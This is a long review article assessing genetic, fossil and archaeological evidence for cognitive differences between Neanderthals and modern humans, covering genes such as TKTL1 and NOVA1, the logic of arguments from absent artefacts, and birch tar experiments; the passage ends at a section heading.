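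The two amino acid changes in the human FOXP2 protein seem to affect the brain. *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* describes experiments in which mice with these changes learned differently and had altered connections between brain cells. But Neanderthals had the same protein, so those effects can't explain a difference between them and us. The remaining candidate is a regulatory variant in FOXP2 that nearly all living people carry and Neanderthals lacked. It could have changed how much of the protein cells made, but nobody has shown that it affected speech.

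### TKTL1

The TKTL1 protein in modern humans differs from the Neanderthal version by one amino acid. In *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans* (2022), Pinson, Xing and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by adding the gene to the developing brains of mice and ferrets and editing it in human organoids. The modern version led to more basal radial glia, a type of precursor cell. When they disrupted TKTL1 in human fetal tissue, the number of these cells fell. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* explains that basal radial glia become a major source of the cortex's neurons as it develops, especially those in the upper layers.

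A team supervised by Wieland Huttner concluded that modern human fetuses produced more neurons than Neanderthal fetuses, particularly in the frontal lobe. Huttner told Max Planck Neuroscience that it was "tempting to speculate" that this had improved the abilities associated with that lobe.

Herai, Semendeferi and Muotri, in their *Comment on "Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis"* (2023), pointed out that some living people have the supposedly Neanderthal variant. Tajima and colleagues give its frequency as 0.03 to 0.2 percent. If the variant had large effects on the brain, these people should be noticeably different. In their *Response to Comment* (2023), Pinson, Maricic and colleagues treated the consequences for the adult brain as a separate question. This is fair, because a developing brain may compensate for an early shortage of cells, but it removes most of the finding's relevance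 to intelligence.

Molz and colleagues then looked for carriers of the Neanderthal-like version in the UK Biobank and found 62. The gene is on the X chromosome, so the 16 men among them had only that version. Five unrelated carriers had brain scans, and the area and thickness of their frontal lobes were mostly within the middle half of the range for 2,145 people without the variant. The researchers also compared the qualifications of nine male carriers with those of matched men. Four of the nine carriers had a college or university degree.

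These results make a very large effect unlikely, but a smaller one is still quite possible. An average based on five people is uncertain by almost 0.9 standard deviations in either direction. With four graduates out of nine, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 14 to 79 percent. Researchers would need to test about 400 carriers to have a good chance of detecting a gap of 0.14 standard deviations, the figure that Schoenemann and colleagues inferred from skulls.

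The researchers had the same difficulty with SSH2, a gene that may help nerve cells grow their branches. They found nothing unusual in the health, education or mood of 19 carriers, and calculated that they could reliably detect effects as small as about 0.58 SD. But they based that calculation on a frequency that corresponds to about 42 carriers. With 19, the smallest effect they could reliably detect is closer to 0.85 SD.

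### NOVA1

The NOVA1 protein helps brain cells edit RNA, the copy of a gene that cells use to make proteins. According to *Advances in development and application of human organoids*, Cleber Trujillo, Alysson Muotri and colleagues chose to study the change in NOVA1 in 2021, from 61 protein changes that separate modern humans from Neanderthals and Denisovans. When they put the Neanderthal version into stem cells, the organoids that grew from those cells were smaller and rougher than the controls. More of the organoids' cells died, and 277 genes differed in activity from the controls, according to *Unraveling Human Brain Development and Evolution Using Organoid Models*. The organoids' electrical activity also differed.

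Tomislav Maricic and colleagues suspected a flaw in the editing. CRISPR cuts DNA, and when a cell repairs the cut, it sometimes deletes a stretch around it. If this happens to one of the two copies of a gene, ordinary sequencing detects only the surviving copy, and the edit looks perfect. Losing a copy of NOVA1 can be serious. Tajima and colleagues mention a patient with one copy missing who had delayed language and learning disabilities. Organoids might therefore grow abnormally because they have half the usual amount of NOVA1, regardless of which version they carry. Muotri's team defended its results in a published reply.

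Riesenberg, Kanis and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient high-precision homology-directed repair-dependent genome editing by HDRobust*, developed a method that largely prevents such deletions. In tests on two other genes, 8 and 13 percent of the cell lines they edited the ordinary way lost copies, compared with none of the 164 they edited with the new method. When they used it to make the NOVA1 change, the organoids' size and shape stayed the same. They used different stem cells from Trujillo's team, so the disagreement isn't entirely resolved, but their experiment deserves more weight because its editing method is less likely to cause deletions. Pääbo worked on both this experiment and the TKTL1 study, and Muotri co-wrote the objection to TKTL1, so each group has disputed the other's leading gene.

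Tajima and colleagues used mice instead of organoids, giving them the modern human version of NOVA1. The mice grew normally and performed as well as other mice on tests of movement and spatial memory. In the midbrain, however, the team found 720 changes in how cells edited RNA. Four of the affected genes were among the 22 that earlier researchers had linked to vocal behaviour; fewer than one would be expected by chance.

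The team then recorded the ultrasonic cries of week-old pups separated from their mothers. The 41 pups with the human version cried about as often as the 40 ordinary pups, but more of their complex calls were high-pitched. Adult males with the human version made high-pitched courtship calls that varied more in frequency. But mothers showed no preference for either group's cries when the researchers played the pups' recordings through speakers.

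The mouse results are more secure than the organoid ones, but they are weak evidence about language, because mouse calls are largely innate and children have to learn words. Molz and colleagues consider the link to spoken language speculative until someone tests the speech of living people with the older variant. There won't be many to test, since Tajima and colleagues found only six exceptions to the modern version among 650,058 human sequences.

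The modern variant is estimated to have given its carriers a reproductive advantage of about 0.08 percent per generation. The evidence for this advantage is modest (p = 0.019). Even if selection did favour the variant, it may have done so for reasons unrelated to speech.

### Lead in fossil teeth

Joannes-Boyau, de Souza and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Impact of intermittent lead exposure on hominid brain evolution* that the modern NOVA1 variant spread because it protected the brain against lead. They used a laser to measure lead in successive layers of 51 fossil teeth from modern humans, Neanderthals, earlier human relatives and extinct apes. A growing tooth traps lead from the body, so bands of lead can reveal repeated exposure. UC San Diego's *Did Lead Limit Brain and Language Development in Neanderthals* reports that 73 percent of the teeth contained lead.

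The team then exposed organoids with either the modern or the Neanderthal version of NOVA1 to lead. Both kinds reacted, but FOXP2 activity changed only in those with the Neanderthal version. Muotri suggested that lead had limited Neanderthals' language and may have contributed to their extinction.

Several steps in this argument lack evidence. The experiment shows a change in gene activity in immature tissue, and nobody has linked a change of that size to the ability to speak. If the editing had removed a copy of NOVA1, as Maricic suspected in the earlier work, that could also have changed how the organoids reacted to lead. In Smithsonian magazine's *Our Human Ancestors Were Exposed to Lead*, Shara Bailey, a specialist on ancient teeth, objects that the teeth don't definitively show exposure in early childhood, when lead would do the most harm. Tanya Smith, another specialist, thinks there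 are too few fossils, from too few places, to establish consistent exposure over two million years. Ancient people may still have encountered lead, but the study is very weak evidence about Neanderthal language.

### Genes for cell division

Before a cell divides, it copies its chromosomes, the packages that hold its DNA, and lines them up so that each daughter cell gets a full set. The cell pauses at this stage, called metaphase, until every chromosome is properly attached. If it moves on too soon, a chromosome may lag behind and end up in the wrong daughter cell.

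Mora-Bermúdez, Kanis and colleagues (2022), in *Longer metaphase and fewer chromosome segregation errors*, studied six amino acid changes in three proteins involved in chromosome segregation, KIF18a, KNL1 and SPAG5. In mouse embryos with all six modern human changes, metaphase in the cortex's precursor cells lasted 5.6 minutes instead of 4.6. The three changes in KIF18a and KNL1 produced the whole effect. When the team reversed those three in human organoids, metaphase shortened from 9.2 minutes to 7.0. This is probably the most convincing experiment on any of the candidate genes, because introducing the changes lengthened metaphase, reversing them shortened it, and the team checked its cell lines for missing copies.

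The evidence that a longer pause prevents errors is weaker. Lagging chromosomes appeared in 9 of 389 divisions in the organoids with the Neanderthal-like proteins and in 4 of 410 in the controls. The rate was more than twice as high, but with so few errors, chance could easily produce such a difference (p ≈ 0.15). Combining these counts with those from the mice gives 16 errors in 712 divisions for the older proteins and 12 in 1,082 for the modern ones, which is stronger evidence but still borderline.

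If the difference is real, more Neanderthal brain cells would have had the wrong number of chromosomes, but it is unclear how much this would have mattered. The team found no change in the thickness of the cortex or the number of neurons in adult mice with the modern versions of KIF18a and KNL1. Pääbo said in MPI-CBG's *Taking your time makes a difference* that researchers still had to find out whether fewer errors affected any trait related to brain function.

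### ADSL

ADSL is an enzyme that helps cells make purines, which they need for DNA and for storing energy. One amino acid change made the enzyme less stable in modern humans. Ju, Lee and colleagues (2025) found regulatory changes that also lower its production (*The activity and expression of adenylosuccinate lyase were reduced*). At least 97 percent of people carry one or two copies of these regulatory variants. The team's estimates suggest that selection favoured the variants about twice as strongly as Tajima and colleagues estimated for NOVA1.

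Ju and colleagues gave mice the modern amino acid and housed them with ordinary littermates in cages that recorded every visit to the water dispensers. The two groups learned to use the dispensers equally fast. When the researchers restricted the water to three hours a night, females with the modern version made 1.8 times as many of the first five visits as ordinary females. When they limited it to one corner of the cage, the ratio was 2.8 for the first 20 visits. Males showed no difference. In a separate dominance test, where two mice met in a narrow tube, neither version of the enzyme gave an advantage.

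Reaching water sooner may not reflect intelligence, since a thirstier or more persistent mouse would do the same. The human evidence is even harder to reconcile with a cognitive advantage. When ADSL is less active, a substance called S-Ado builds up in the fluid around the brain. Using genetic data on intelligence from 269,867 people, Ju and colleagues found that variants associated with higher S-Ado tended to be associated with slightly lower scores. The genetic correlation was only −0.13, but we would expect the opposite if reduced ADSL activity had made modern humans cleverer. Ju and colleagues note that the effect may have been different in prehistoric conditions, and that today's intelligence tests may not measure whatever selection favoured.

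### Where Neanderthal DNA is missing

Geneticists can also look at what happened to Neanderthal genes after interbreeding. Different people carry different pieces of Neanderthal DNA, but there are long stretches of the genome where almost nobody has any. Geneticists call these stretches introgression deserts. Introgression is the movement of DNA from one population into another through interbreeding.

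One of the largest deserts, on chromosome 7, includes FOXP2. Some researchers took this as a sign that selection had removed Neanderthal variants affecting the brain or speech because they harmed the people who inherited them. But the region contains many other genes, and the absence of Neanderthal DNA there doesn't show which gene was responsible. Selection can also remove harmless variants along with a harmful one nearby. *Our Tangled Family Tree* notes that some deserts lie where chromosomes rarely exchange pieces, which makes it harder for a harmless variant to separate from a harmful one. Deserts on the X chromosome may have arisen because the mixture of genes reduced male fertility, in which case the Neanderthal variants could have worked well in Neanderthals.

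A more general explanation doesn't involve the brain in particular. In a small population, chance has more influence on which variants spread, so slightly harmful mutations can become common. *Functional consequences of archaic introgression and their impact on fitness* puts the Neanderthals' effective population size (a measure of how strongly chance affects a population's genes) at about a tenth of modern humans'. Kelley Harris and Rasmus Nielsen simulated the consequences in 2016 and estimated that the average Neanderthal's fitness (expected success in surviving and reproducing) was at least 40 percent lower than the average modern human's. After interbreeding, selection in the much larger modern human population would have removed many of the harmful mutations inherited from Neanderthals. *The Strength of Selection against Neanderthal Introgression* found that the pattern of Neanderthal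 DNA in living people fits selection against many variants, each only weakly harmful.

This explanation accounts for more of the pattern than selection against a few brain genes does, but it doesn't rule out a cognitive difference. Since so many genes affect the brain, a general excess of harmful mutations could have slightly lowered Neanderthals' average ability along with their health and fertility. Harris and Nielsen's figure can't be converted into a cognitive gap, because it combines every effect on survival and reproduction and depends on how harmful they assumed typical mutations were.

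### From one gene to a population

In living people, differences in test scores reflect thousands of genetic variants, nearly all with tiny effects, as well as upbringing and health. If Neanderthals and modern humans differed genetically in ability, the gap would be the sum of all the relevant differences:

inborn gap = sum, over all variants, of (effect of one copy × difference in the average number of copies)

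Some genetic differences would favour modern humans and others Neanderthals. Suppose that 1,000 of the roughly 31,000 single-letter changes affected ability, each moving the average by 0.01 SD. If each change were equally likely to favour either population, most would cancel out and the typical gap would be about 0.3 SD (0.01 times the square root of 1,000), in either direction. If 55 percent favoured modern humans, the expected gap would be 1 SD in their favour. Measuring ten of the 1,000 effects perfectly would not be enough to tell these two situations apart.

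No one has measured the effect of any of these genetic differences in standard deviations of cognitive ability, and there is no known way to convert an extra minute of metaphase or a larger stock of precursor cells into those units. Researchers have also concentrated on genes already linked to brain development or disorders, where an effect was most likely to appear, so the differences they have studied are not a representative sample. Both Molz and colleagues and Ju and colleagues recommend studying many changes together, but researchers would still need a way to translate the results into adult behaviour.

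Geneticists also can't measure the effects of these changes with the large studies that link variants to test scores, because those studies compare people who have a variant with people who don't, and almost everyone has these changes. They can test the Neanderthal variants that survive in some living people, but those variants are a biased sample because selection has already removed many of the harmful ones.

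## What surviving objects can and cannot show about a mind

Skulls and genes provide evidence about the Neanderthal brain. To learn how Neanderthals used it, archaeologists depend on the few Neanderthal-made objects that have lasted 40,000 years or more. A single object can establish that its maker had a certain ability, but the absence of such objects is much weaker evidence that Neanderthals lacked it. Much of the argument about Neanderthal intelligence has been about how to interpret these absences.

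### From an object to an ability

An excavator who finds a shell with a hole in it among Neanderthal tools and concludes that Neanderthals used symbols is making several assumptions. The excavator assumes that the shell is as old as the tools, that someone made the hole or at least picked the shell up because of it, and that someone wore the shell. The excavator also assumes that wearing it told other people something by shared convention, such as which family the wearer came from, and that using a sign like that requires the mental ability in question.

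If all these steps hold, one shell is enough to establish the capacity. The archaeologist Matthias Blessing (2025) argues in *Behavioural modernity is dead* that, for this reason, it doesn't matter how often Neanderthals made such things. Strictly, one shell shows that at least one Neanderthal had the capacity, which is enough to rule out a large inborn gap but not a small one.

Inferring a lack of ability from a lack of shells is far less safe than inferring ability from their presence. Excavators cannot observe capacity directly. They see only performance, meaning what people actually did, and only the part of it that left a trace. Hearing someone play a violin sonata shows that they can play the violin, but someone nobody has heard play may be unable to, may own no violin, or may practise alone. Concluding from the silence that they cannot play is the mistake logicians call denying the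 antecedent.

Yotam Ben-Oren and colleagues point out that before archaeologists can find a kind of object, someone has to invent it, other people have to adopt it, and an example has to survive. If any of these steps fails, archaeologists find nothing, just as they would if people had lacked the ability to make it. They also note that an invention can take a long time to catch on. Early humans in Zambia were joining worked timbers about 476,000 years ago, and Neanderthals built structures in a French cave about 176,000 years ago, but building became common only after 50,000 years ago. The early builders clearly had the ability, so something else must explain the delay. More speculatively, Ben-Oren and colleagues suggest that symbolic thought may need early exposure to symbols, much as children need early exposure to language. If so, a population could have had the capacity for thousands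 of years without using it.

Researchers have made this mistake about living people too. The Tasmanians were modern humans with a small toolkit. Annemieke Milks, who studies early weapons, recalls that in 1911 a scholar named Noetling took the absence of stone points on their wooden spears as a sign that they lacked a modern mind. In 1977 Rhys Jones wrote of a "strangulation of the mind" in Tasmania.

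The opposite mistake is to see rich symbolism in an object that has a plainer explanation. Some archaeologists call this the false-symbol problem. Ochre, a red iron-rich mineral, is the usual example. People can use it to paint their bodies, but also to make glue, tan leather or keep off insects. Blessing mentions the old joke that archaeologists call anything "ritual" if they don't know what it was for, and thinks specialists in this period now use "symbolic" in much the same way.

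Even a genuine ornament may not show that its maker had language, because language requires grammar and it isn't obvious that making a necklace does. Children's understanding of symbols develops on a different schedule from their grammar, so the two abilities are at least partly separate.

Experiments can sometimes narrow the possibilities. Tylén and colleagues tested people's responses to engravings from two South African sites, Blombos and Diepkloof. They found that the designs had become easier to notice, remember and copy over about 30,000 years, as one would expect if people were using them to communicate. Cheng Liu and Dietrich Stout consider this good evidence of communication, but not of symbolic thought.

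Blessing also complains that researchers apply a double standard, accepting ornaments as symbols when modern humans made them but doubting them when Neanderthals did. The complaint is fair. Applying one standard to both populations would also mean rejecting some early symbols credited to modern humans.

### The checklist for a modern mind

Behavioural modernity is a disputed label for the behaviours that researchers once thought marked a fully modern mind. They looked for physical traces of these behaviours and dated the modern mind from when the traces appeared. These are some of the abilities they hoped to detect and the evidence they proposed.

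| Ability | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|
| Language | Cave paintings, engravings, pierced shell beads, eyed needles, elaborate burials |
| Working memory | Snares and traps, stone tools fixed to handles, figurines, beads |
| Creative thought | Beads, figurines, artwork |
| Advance planning | Boats and sea crossings, composite tools, materials carried over long distances |
| Ritual | Pigments, crystals carried to a site |
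| Complex thought in general | Heat-treated stone, glues, compound paints, grass bedding |

Researchers cite beads as evidence of language, working memory and creative thought. If the same string of beads can be used as evidence of all three, researchers haven't established which of these abilities a person needs to make it.

The answer also depends largely on the choice of evidence. Modern humans or their direct ancestors were using ochre in Kenya about 295,000 years ago. Pierced shell beads appear in North Africa at least 142,000 years ago. Richard Klein, who accepts only carefully shaped beads and unmistakable art, puts the change at 50,000 to 40,000 years ago. The anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones raises the more basic difficulty that nobody has described what a not-quite-modern human mind would have been like. Living apes are little help, because the proposed tests involve abilities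 far beyond theirs.

### What three living peoples would leave behind

In *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, the anthropologist Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes (2025) applied this kind of test to people whose cognitive abilities are not in doubt. He used unusually complete lists of the belongings of three African peoples who lived mainly by hunting and gathering when ethnographers compiled the lists: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Mbuti of the Congo rainforest and the G//ana of Botswana. All three have complex languages, myths, rituals and music.

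The lists contained 256 artefacts with 362 parts. Stibbard-Hawkes recorded whether each artefact had any part made of a material that normally lasts, such as stone, bone, shell or metal. Wood, bark, hide, fibre and feathers counted as perishable. An artefact counted as symbolic if it was a decoration, an ornament, a musical instrument, a toy or anything else with no clear practical use.

He deliberately made these categories generous. For example, he counted horn as lasting, although its outer sheath rots, and toys as symbolic, although a child's small bow is mainly for practice. The coding reflects what an outsider would take for a symbol, so it inevitably misses plain objects that mean a great deal to their owners.

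Much of what would last came from trade with farming and herding neighbours, who supplied metal, glass and plastic. People in the Palaeolithic had none of these materials, so the figures relevant to them leave out every artefact with a traded part. The probabilities are estimates from a statistical model, and the ranges show their uncertainty.

| | Hadza | Mbuti | G//ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefacts listed, including traded ones | 90 | 97 | 69 |
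| Chance that an artefact has a lasting part | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Chance that a symbolic artefact has a lasting part | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| 90% range for symbolic artefacts | 0.04–0.22 | 0.01–0.11 | 0.11–0.56 |
| Symbolic artefacts with a lasting part | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Only seven symbolic artefacts qualified. The Hadza had beads made from baboon knuckle bones and from ostrich eggshell, though they no longer use the eggshell ones. The G//ana had a headband, a waistband and a necklace of eggshell beads, and a dancing rattle made of insect cocoons with bits of eggshell inside. The Mbuti had a ritual horn made of ivory or antelope horn, though they more often make it from wood. An archaeologist probably wouldn't recognise the rattle fragments as anything and might not recognise the horn, which would leave five kinds of beadwork.

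Durable beads are not inevitable either. Making them from ostrich eggshell takes several steps and five tools, and ostriches live only in certain regions. The Hadza also made beads from twigs, tubers and acacia pods, and the Mbuti use seeds. If the Hadza and G//ana had made only perishable beads like these, none of the three peoples would have left a lasting symbol that an archaeologist could easily recognise.

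Trade may have hidden an earlier use of stone or bone symbols, because people could have given them up once they had metal and glass. Stibbard-Hawkes therefore checked each symbolic artefact that had durable traded parts. The alternatives to glass beads and metal bells were mostly seeds, twigs and wood. Metal had replaced stone and bone in many tools, but mostly in those used for hunting, preparing food and making other things.

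Practical tools also generally survive better. Excluding traded materials, tools for making other things had a 17% to 41% chance of containing a lasting part, depending on the people, compared with 1% or 2% for clothing. Preservation bias, the loss of wood, hide and fibre while stone and bone survive, therefore makes an ancient people look more practical than they were. It can also make toolmaking seem much older than dress or decoration, even if they all began at the same time.

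These results show that the Mbuti express symbols in perishable materials with almost no use of bone or stone. They are a strong counterexample to the view of the archaeologist Steven Mithen, who thought such a practice unlikely.

### How likely is an empty record?

Imagine a people who made 20 kinds of symbolic object. If each kind has a chance *p* of containing a lasting part, independently of the others, then:

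chance that no kind would last = (1 − *p*)²⁰

On this calculation, the chance that a people would be missing from the symbolic record is about 29 percent with the Mbuti figure of 0.06, 6 percent with the Hadza figure, and 0.02 percent with the G//ana figure. A people like the Mbuti could therefore quite easily be missing.

The weak point is the assumption that different kinds of object survive independently. All four of the G//ana artefacts are on the list because of ostrich eggshell. If the G//ana had lived where there were no ostriches, or had preferred seeds, all four would have been missing from it. In the most extreme case, either every kind of object lasts or none does, and the chance that none would last is 1 − *p*.

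| Assumption | Mbuti (*p* = 0.06) | Hadza (*p* = 0.13) | G//ana (*p* = 0.34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each kind of object survives independently | 29% | 6% | 0.02% |
| All kinds survive or perish together | 94% | 87% | 66% |

The truth probably lies between the two rows. Even the second row may be optimistic, because a durable part can still dissolve in acid soil, lie where nobody digs, or look like an ordinary piece of bone.

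Other omissions have the opposite effect. The study counted kinds of object but not the number made of each kind, and a people who make beads by the thousand are much easier to detect than one with a single horn per camp. The lists also cover at most 80 years, whereas an archaeological site may span millennia, during which fashions and materials change. Suppose ten unconnected peoples each had the Mbuti's odds. If each object survived or perished independently, the chance that all ten peoples would leave nothing would be about 4 in a million. If each people's objects all survived or perished together, the chance would be 54 percent. A long absence over a wide region can therefore be anything from very strong evidence to almost none, depending on how people chose their materials.

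Stibbard-Hawkes accepts that modern humans might tend to reinvent lasting symbols eventually. If so, broad trends could still reflect differences in ability. His counterexample is Australia and the islands to its north-west, where modern humans have lived for at least 50,000 years but early symbolic finds are scarce compared with Europe's. However, archaeologists keep finding more evidence there of ochre and of shells carried over long distances.

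Bone and shell decay in the same way whoever carved them, so where Neanderthals and modern humans lived in similar places at similar times, decay could make one population look less symbolic than the other only if they used different materials. Robert Kelly and colleagues concluded in 2023 that preservation doesn't account for the rapid increase in symbolic artefacts after 45,000 years ago. They may well be right, but people could have started making more of these artefacts because of changes in population, contact or custom rather than in cognition.

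### Equal minds by default?

Stibbard-Hawkes thinks that archaeologists habitually treat ancient people as mentally primitive until an object proves otherwise. He grants that this isn't unreasonable, given how different humans are from other apes. But when experts have changed their views, they have nearly always moved toward crediting ancient people with sophisticated minds, which suggests that the starting assumption underestimates them. He proposes either taking no position in advance or assuming, until someone proves otherwise, that all members of the genus *Homo* had comparable capacities.

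The second option drew most of the criticism in the commentaries published with his paper. Matteo Bedetti and Colin Allen think it goes much too far for the earliest members of the genus, who had far smaller brains and a narrower range of tools. Their objection hardly affects Neanderthals, whom they expect to have been about as sophisticated as we are. They would prefer to base the starting assumption for each species on the evidence for that species, rather than adopt one for the whole genus.

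The linguist Aritz Irurtzun defends arguments from absence. If an ability makes a certain kind of object more likely, then a thorough search that finds no such objects must make the ability at least slightly less likely. This is correct, and the Mbuti figures give an estimate of how much less. Suppose a researcher starts by assuming a 50 percent chance that an ancient people were capable of symbolism, and that a capable people would have made 20 kinds of symbolic object and an incapable people none. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that they were capable falls to 22 percent if the kinds survive independently (0.29 ÷ 1.29), but only to 48 percent if they all survive or perish together (0.94 ÷ 1.94). If instead half of all capable peoples never made such objects, which Ben-Oren and colleagues would consider quite possible, the 22 percent figure rises to 39 percent.

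Irurtzun also objects that an assumption of equal minds could never be overturned, because no find can show that a species lacked an ability. But this conflicts with Irurtzun's own point that a thorough but fruitless search can count against an ability. Such a search could also count against the assumption of equal minds.

Liu and Stout accuse Stibbard-Hawkes of attacking straw men. In their view, archaeologists mostly treat missing objects as a matter of probability, and his disagreement with Kelly's team is about the odds, not a logical fallacy. They have a point, but archaeologists had lacked estimates of those odds, and his lists supply some. Lluís Barceló-Coblijn adds that Mbuti nets, pipes and patterned bark cloth do show a modern mind, and regards the marks and fibres attributed to Neanderthals as much weaker evidence. But nearly all the Mbuti objects he relies on would rot, so an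 archaeologist in the distant future would have almost none of them to study.

Taking no position in advance seems the better of the two proposals. Modern humans and Neanderthals evolved largely separately for several hundred thousand years, so exactly equal cognitive abilities would be a little surprising, but that separation is no reason to expect modern humans to have had the advantage.

### Whether to drop the idea of modernity

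Some researchers, including John Shea in 2011 and Anton Killin in 2026, have argued for abandoning the concept of behavioural modernity. The label has led to some strange conclusions. The first people to reach Australia must have crossed open sea, but they left few lasting signs of complex technology afterwards. In 2011 the philosopher Kim Sterelny suggested that "Australians ceased to be modern after they arrived", a conclusion that Stibbard-Hawkes questions.

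Sterelny has since revised his account. In *Farewell to Behavioural Modernity?*, Sterelny and Hiscock (2025) argue that the way people live has gradually become detached from their inborn abilities. Early in human evolution, people mostly learned things they could have worked out alone, so a change in their tools probably reflected a change in their brains. As skills built up over generations, people depended more on what others could teach them. Much of the variation between societies then came from how they were organised and how well they passed on knowledge.

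Sterelny and Hiscock's main evidence comes from Africa, where new techniques appeared in one region, lasted for some thousands of years and then disappeared. At one southern African site, people made flasks from ostrich eggs and heated stone in a distinctive way from about 90,000 to 80,000 years ago. Later finds there look like those from neighbouring sites. It is hard to believe that an inborn ability appeared and disappeared with these techniques. Sterelny and Hiscock also doubt Dunbar's claim that brain size limits the size of social networks, which the argument about Neanderthals' large eyes depended on. People keep track of one another using names, stories, dress and reminders from friends, so they don't have to rely on memory alone.

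This is a good reason not to infer an inborn change from every new technique. But Neanderthals and modern humans could still have differed in inborn ability, even with all these social causes at work. Sterelny and Hiscock themselves think it almost certain that people living 800,000 years ago had skills that the earliest members of our genus could not have acquired.

In *The Fate of Behavioral Modernity*, Meneganzin (2025) accepts that the concept needs tidying up and perhaps a new name, but opposes dropping it because researchers still have a transition in human behaviour to explain. This is reasonable, and it means the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Researchers can study why beads, figurines and local styles became common without calling the people who lacked them less modern. The word "modern" is most misleading in comparisons between modern humans and Neanderthals,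 because it defines the measure by the group expected to do better.

### Little reason to make art

Neanderthals may simply have had less use for art than modern humans did. Some archaeologists argue this because the ornaments, pigments and engravings of Neanderthals and early modern humans differ more in number than in kind. Two African sites, Bizmoune and Blombos, have produced 101 shell beads between them, far more than all known Neanderthal ornaments.

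On this view, people wear ornaments mainly to show others who they are. A pendant adds little in a family camp where everyone knows you, but is more useful if you regularly meet strangers. A shared local style helps when many groups meet and need to tell one another apart. Neanderthals seem to have lived in small, scattered groups and rarely carried materials far, so they would have had little need for ornaments or local styles. A Neanderthal might still have painted a rock or worn a shell, but others would have had no strong reason to copy it, and the practice would often have ended with the person who started it. Modern human art more often occurs in clusters, sometimes with recognisable local traditions, as one would expect if people were copying one another.

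The idea is testable because it predicts that a group that loses contact with its neighbours will go back to simpler and more personal kinds of art. Its supporters suggest Tasmania and Baja California as possible cases, though researchers disagree about whether isolation simplified Tasmanian culture.

This explanation has two problems when applied to Neanderthals. The very small groups in Siberia are a poor guide to Neanderthals in western Europe, who may have met too many strangers for it to apply. Its supporters also acknowledge that the same scattered finds could result if Neanderthals were somewhat worse at learning from one another.

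The best way to separate these explanations would be to look at modern humans who lived in equally small and scattered groups. Those who lived before about 100,000 years ago come closest, and most of them left as little art as Neanderthals did. But they also had more elongated braincases than people today, so a difference in brains could still explain why their descendants made much more art.

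## Glue, cord, fire and hunting gear

Tools are easier to interpret than ornaments in one respect, because researchers can make and use the same glue or weapon to see what the work involves. Archaeologists try to infer from the steps how far ahead the maker planned, how much the maker had to keep in mind, and whether anyone could have learned the technique without a teacher. But people can often make the same product by an easy method or a hard one, and usually only the product survives. Archaeologists have argued about this most over birch tar.

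### Turning birch bark into glue

Birch tar is a black adhesive that Neanderthals used to fix stone tools to handles, or moulded around a tool as a grip. Birches don't ooze anything sticky, so the tar has to be made by heating the bark. Heat breaks the large molecules in the bark into smaller ones, which escape as vapour and oily liquid. Most of this burns if there is plenty of air, but with little air it survives and thickens into tar as it cools. Later people kept air out by heating the bark in sealed pots, but Neanderthals had no pottery.

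Koch and Schmidt (2022), in *A new method for birch tar making*, count only five confirmed pieces of Neanderthal tar, from Campitello Quarry in Italy, Königsaue in Germany and the Zandmotor beach in the Netherlands. *Identifying Palaeolithic birch tar production techniques* dates the Campitello finds to at least 190,000 years ago, long before modern humans settled in Europe. The others are about 80,000 to 43,000 years old.

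Many archaeologists thought that making birch tar required keeping the bark between 340 and 370 °C, which would have taken fine control of a fire. Kozowyk, Soressi and colleagues tested this in *Experimental methods for the Palaeolithic dry distillation of birch bark* (2017) by making tar in three ways without pots, trying each method at least five times.

| Method | What the maker does | Best yield per 100 g of bark | Most tar from one run |
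|---|---|---|---|
| Ash mound | Covers a tight roll of bark with embers and ash, then scrapes tar from between the layers | 1.0 g | about 1 g |
| Pit roll | Stands a roll of bark in a small pit, over a bark cup, and puts embers on top | 2.4 g | 1.8 g |
| Raised structure | Lays bark on a screen of twigs over a pit with a cup in it, seals it under wet earth and keeps a fire burning around the mound for hours | 9.6 g | 15.7 g |

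None of the methods needed strict temperature control. Tar forms at temperatures from about 250 °C to more than 500 °C, and every successful run had a suitable zone between the hot embers and the cool ground. The flames around the raised structure reached 900 °C, but the earth kept the bark at about 450 °C or less and the cup below 150 °C.

The ash mound has the fewest parts but takes the most skill. The maker has to keep adding ash when the roll smokes too much and embers when it seems too cold, and the team member with the most practice got the most consistent results. The raised structure needs more parts and more firewood, but once it is sealed the maker only has to keep the fire going. The more complicated method therefore takes more planning beforehand but less judgement during the burn.

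Even the low yields of the simpler methods would have been enough to make the pieces found at Campitello and Königsaue. Kozowyk and colleagues estimated that the largest Campitello lump weighed at most 14.6 grams, which these methods could produce in six to eleven runs. They put the original weight of the larger Königsaue piece at 5.7 grams, based on its outer dimensions. A later scan put its volume at only 1.1 cubic centimetres and its weight at 1.35 grams, so a single good pit roll could have supplied it.

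The experiments also suggested how someone might have discovered tar. A tight roll of birch bark pulled half-burnt from a fire sometimes has a sticky trace inside. Covering the roll with ash, putting it in a hole and adding a cup are small improvements to this method. On this account, the inventors had to notice the stickiness and see a use for it, but they didn't need a great leap of imagination.

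### Tar on a stone

All three methods kept air away from the bark. Schmidt, Blessing and colleagues (2019), in *Birch tar production does not prove Neanderthal behavioral complexity*, found that this was unnecessary. They burned birch bark next to an upright stone. Some of the vapour settled on the stone as tar before it could burn, and they scraped the tar off. Collecting the bark and making a usable amount of tar took three hours.

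The tar contained the chemical markers found in ancient samples. University of Tübingen's *One argument for Neanderthal genius debunked* (2019) reports that the team used the tar to glue a stone scraper to a wooden handle, and that the glue held while they scraped the tough membrane off a calf's thigh bone. The tar was also stronger than tar made by the low-air methods.

Birch bark is good tinder, and Neanderthal hearths often contained stones of the right size, so people could easily have come across tar by accident many times. Claudio Tennie, one of the team, speculated that Neanderthals rediscovered it repeatedly without passing the knowledge on. If so, a lump of tar is not evidence of planning or teaching.

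This result removed the old argument but did not show how Neanderthals made their tar. The open-air method, called condensation, produces very little. In one filmed session, Patrick Schmidt used three stones at once and got 0.3 grams, less than a quarter of the weight of the larger Königsaue piece. Someone who wanted more would have had a reason to look for a better method. Five pieces spread over some 150,000 years are also too few to show whether Neanderthals repeatedly rediscovered how to make tar or passed the knowledge down over many generations.

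### Chemical traces at Königsaue

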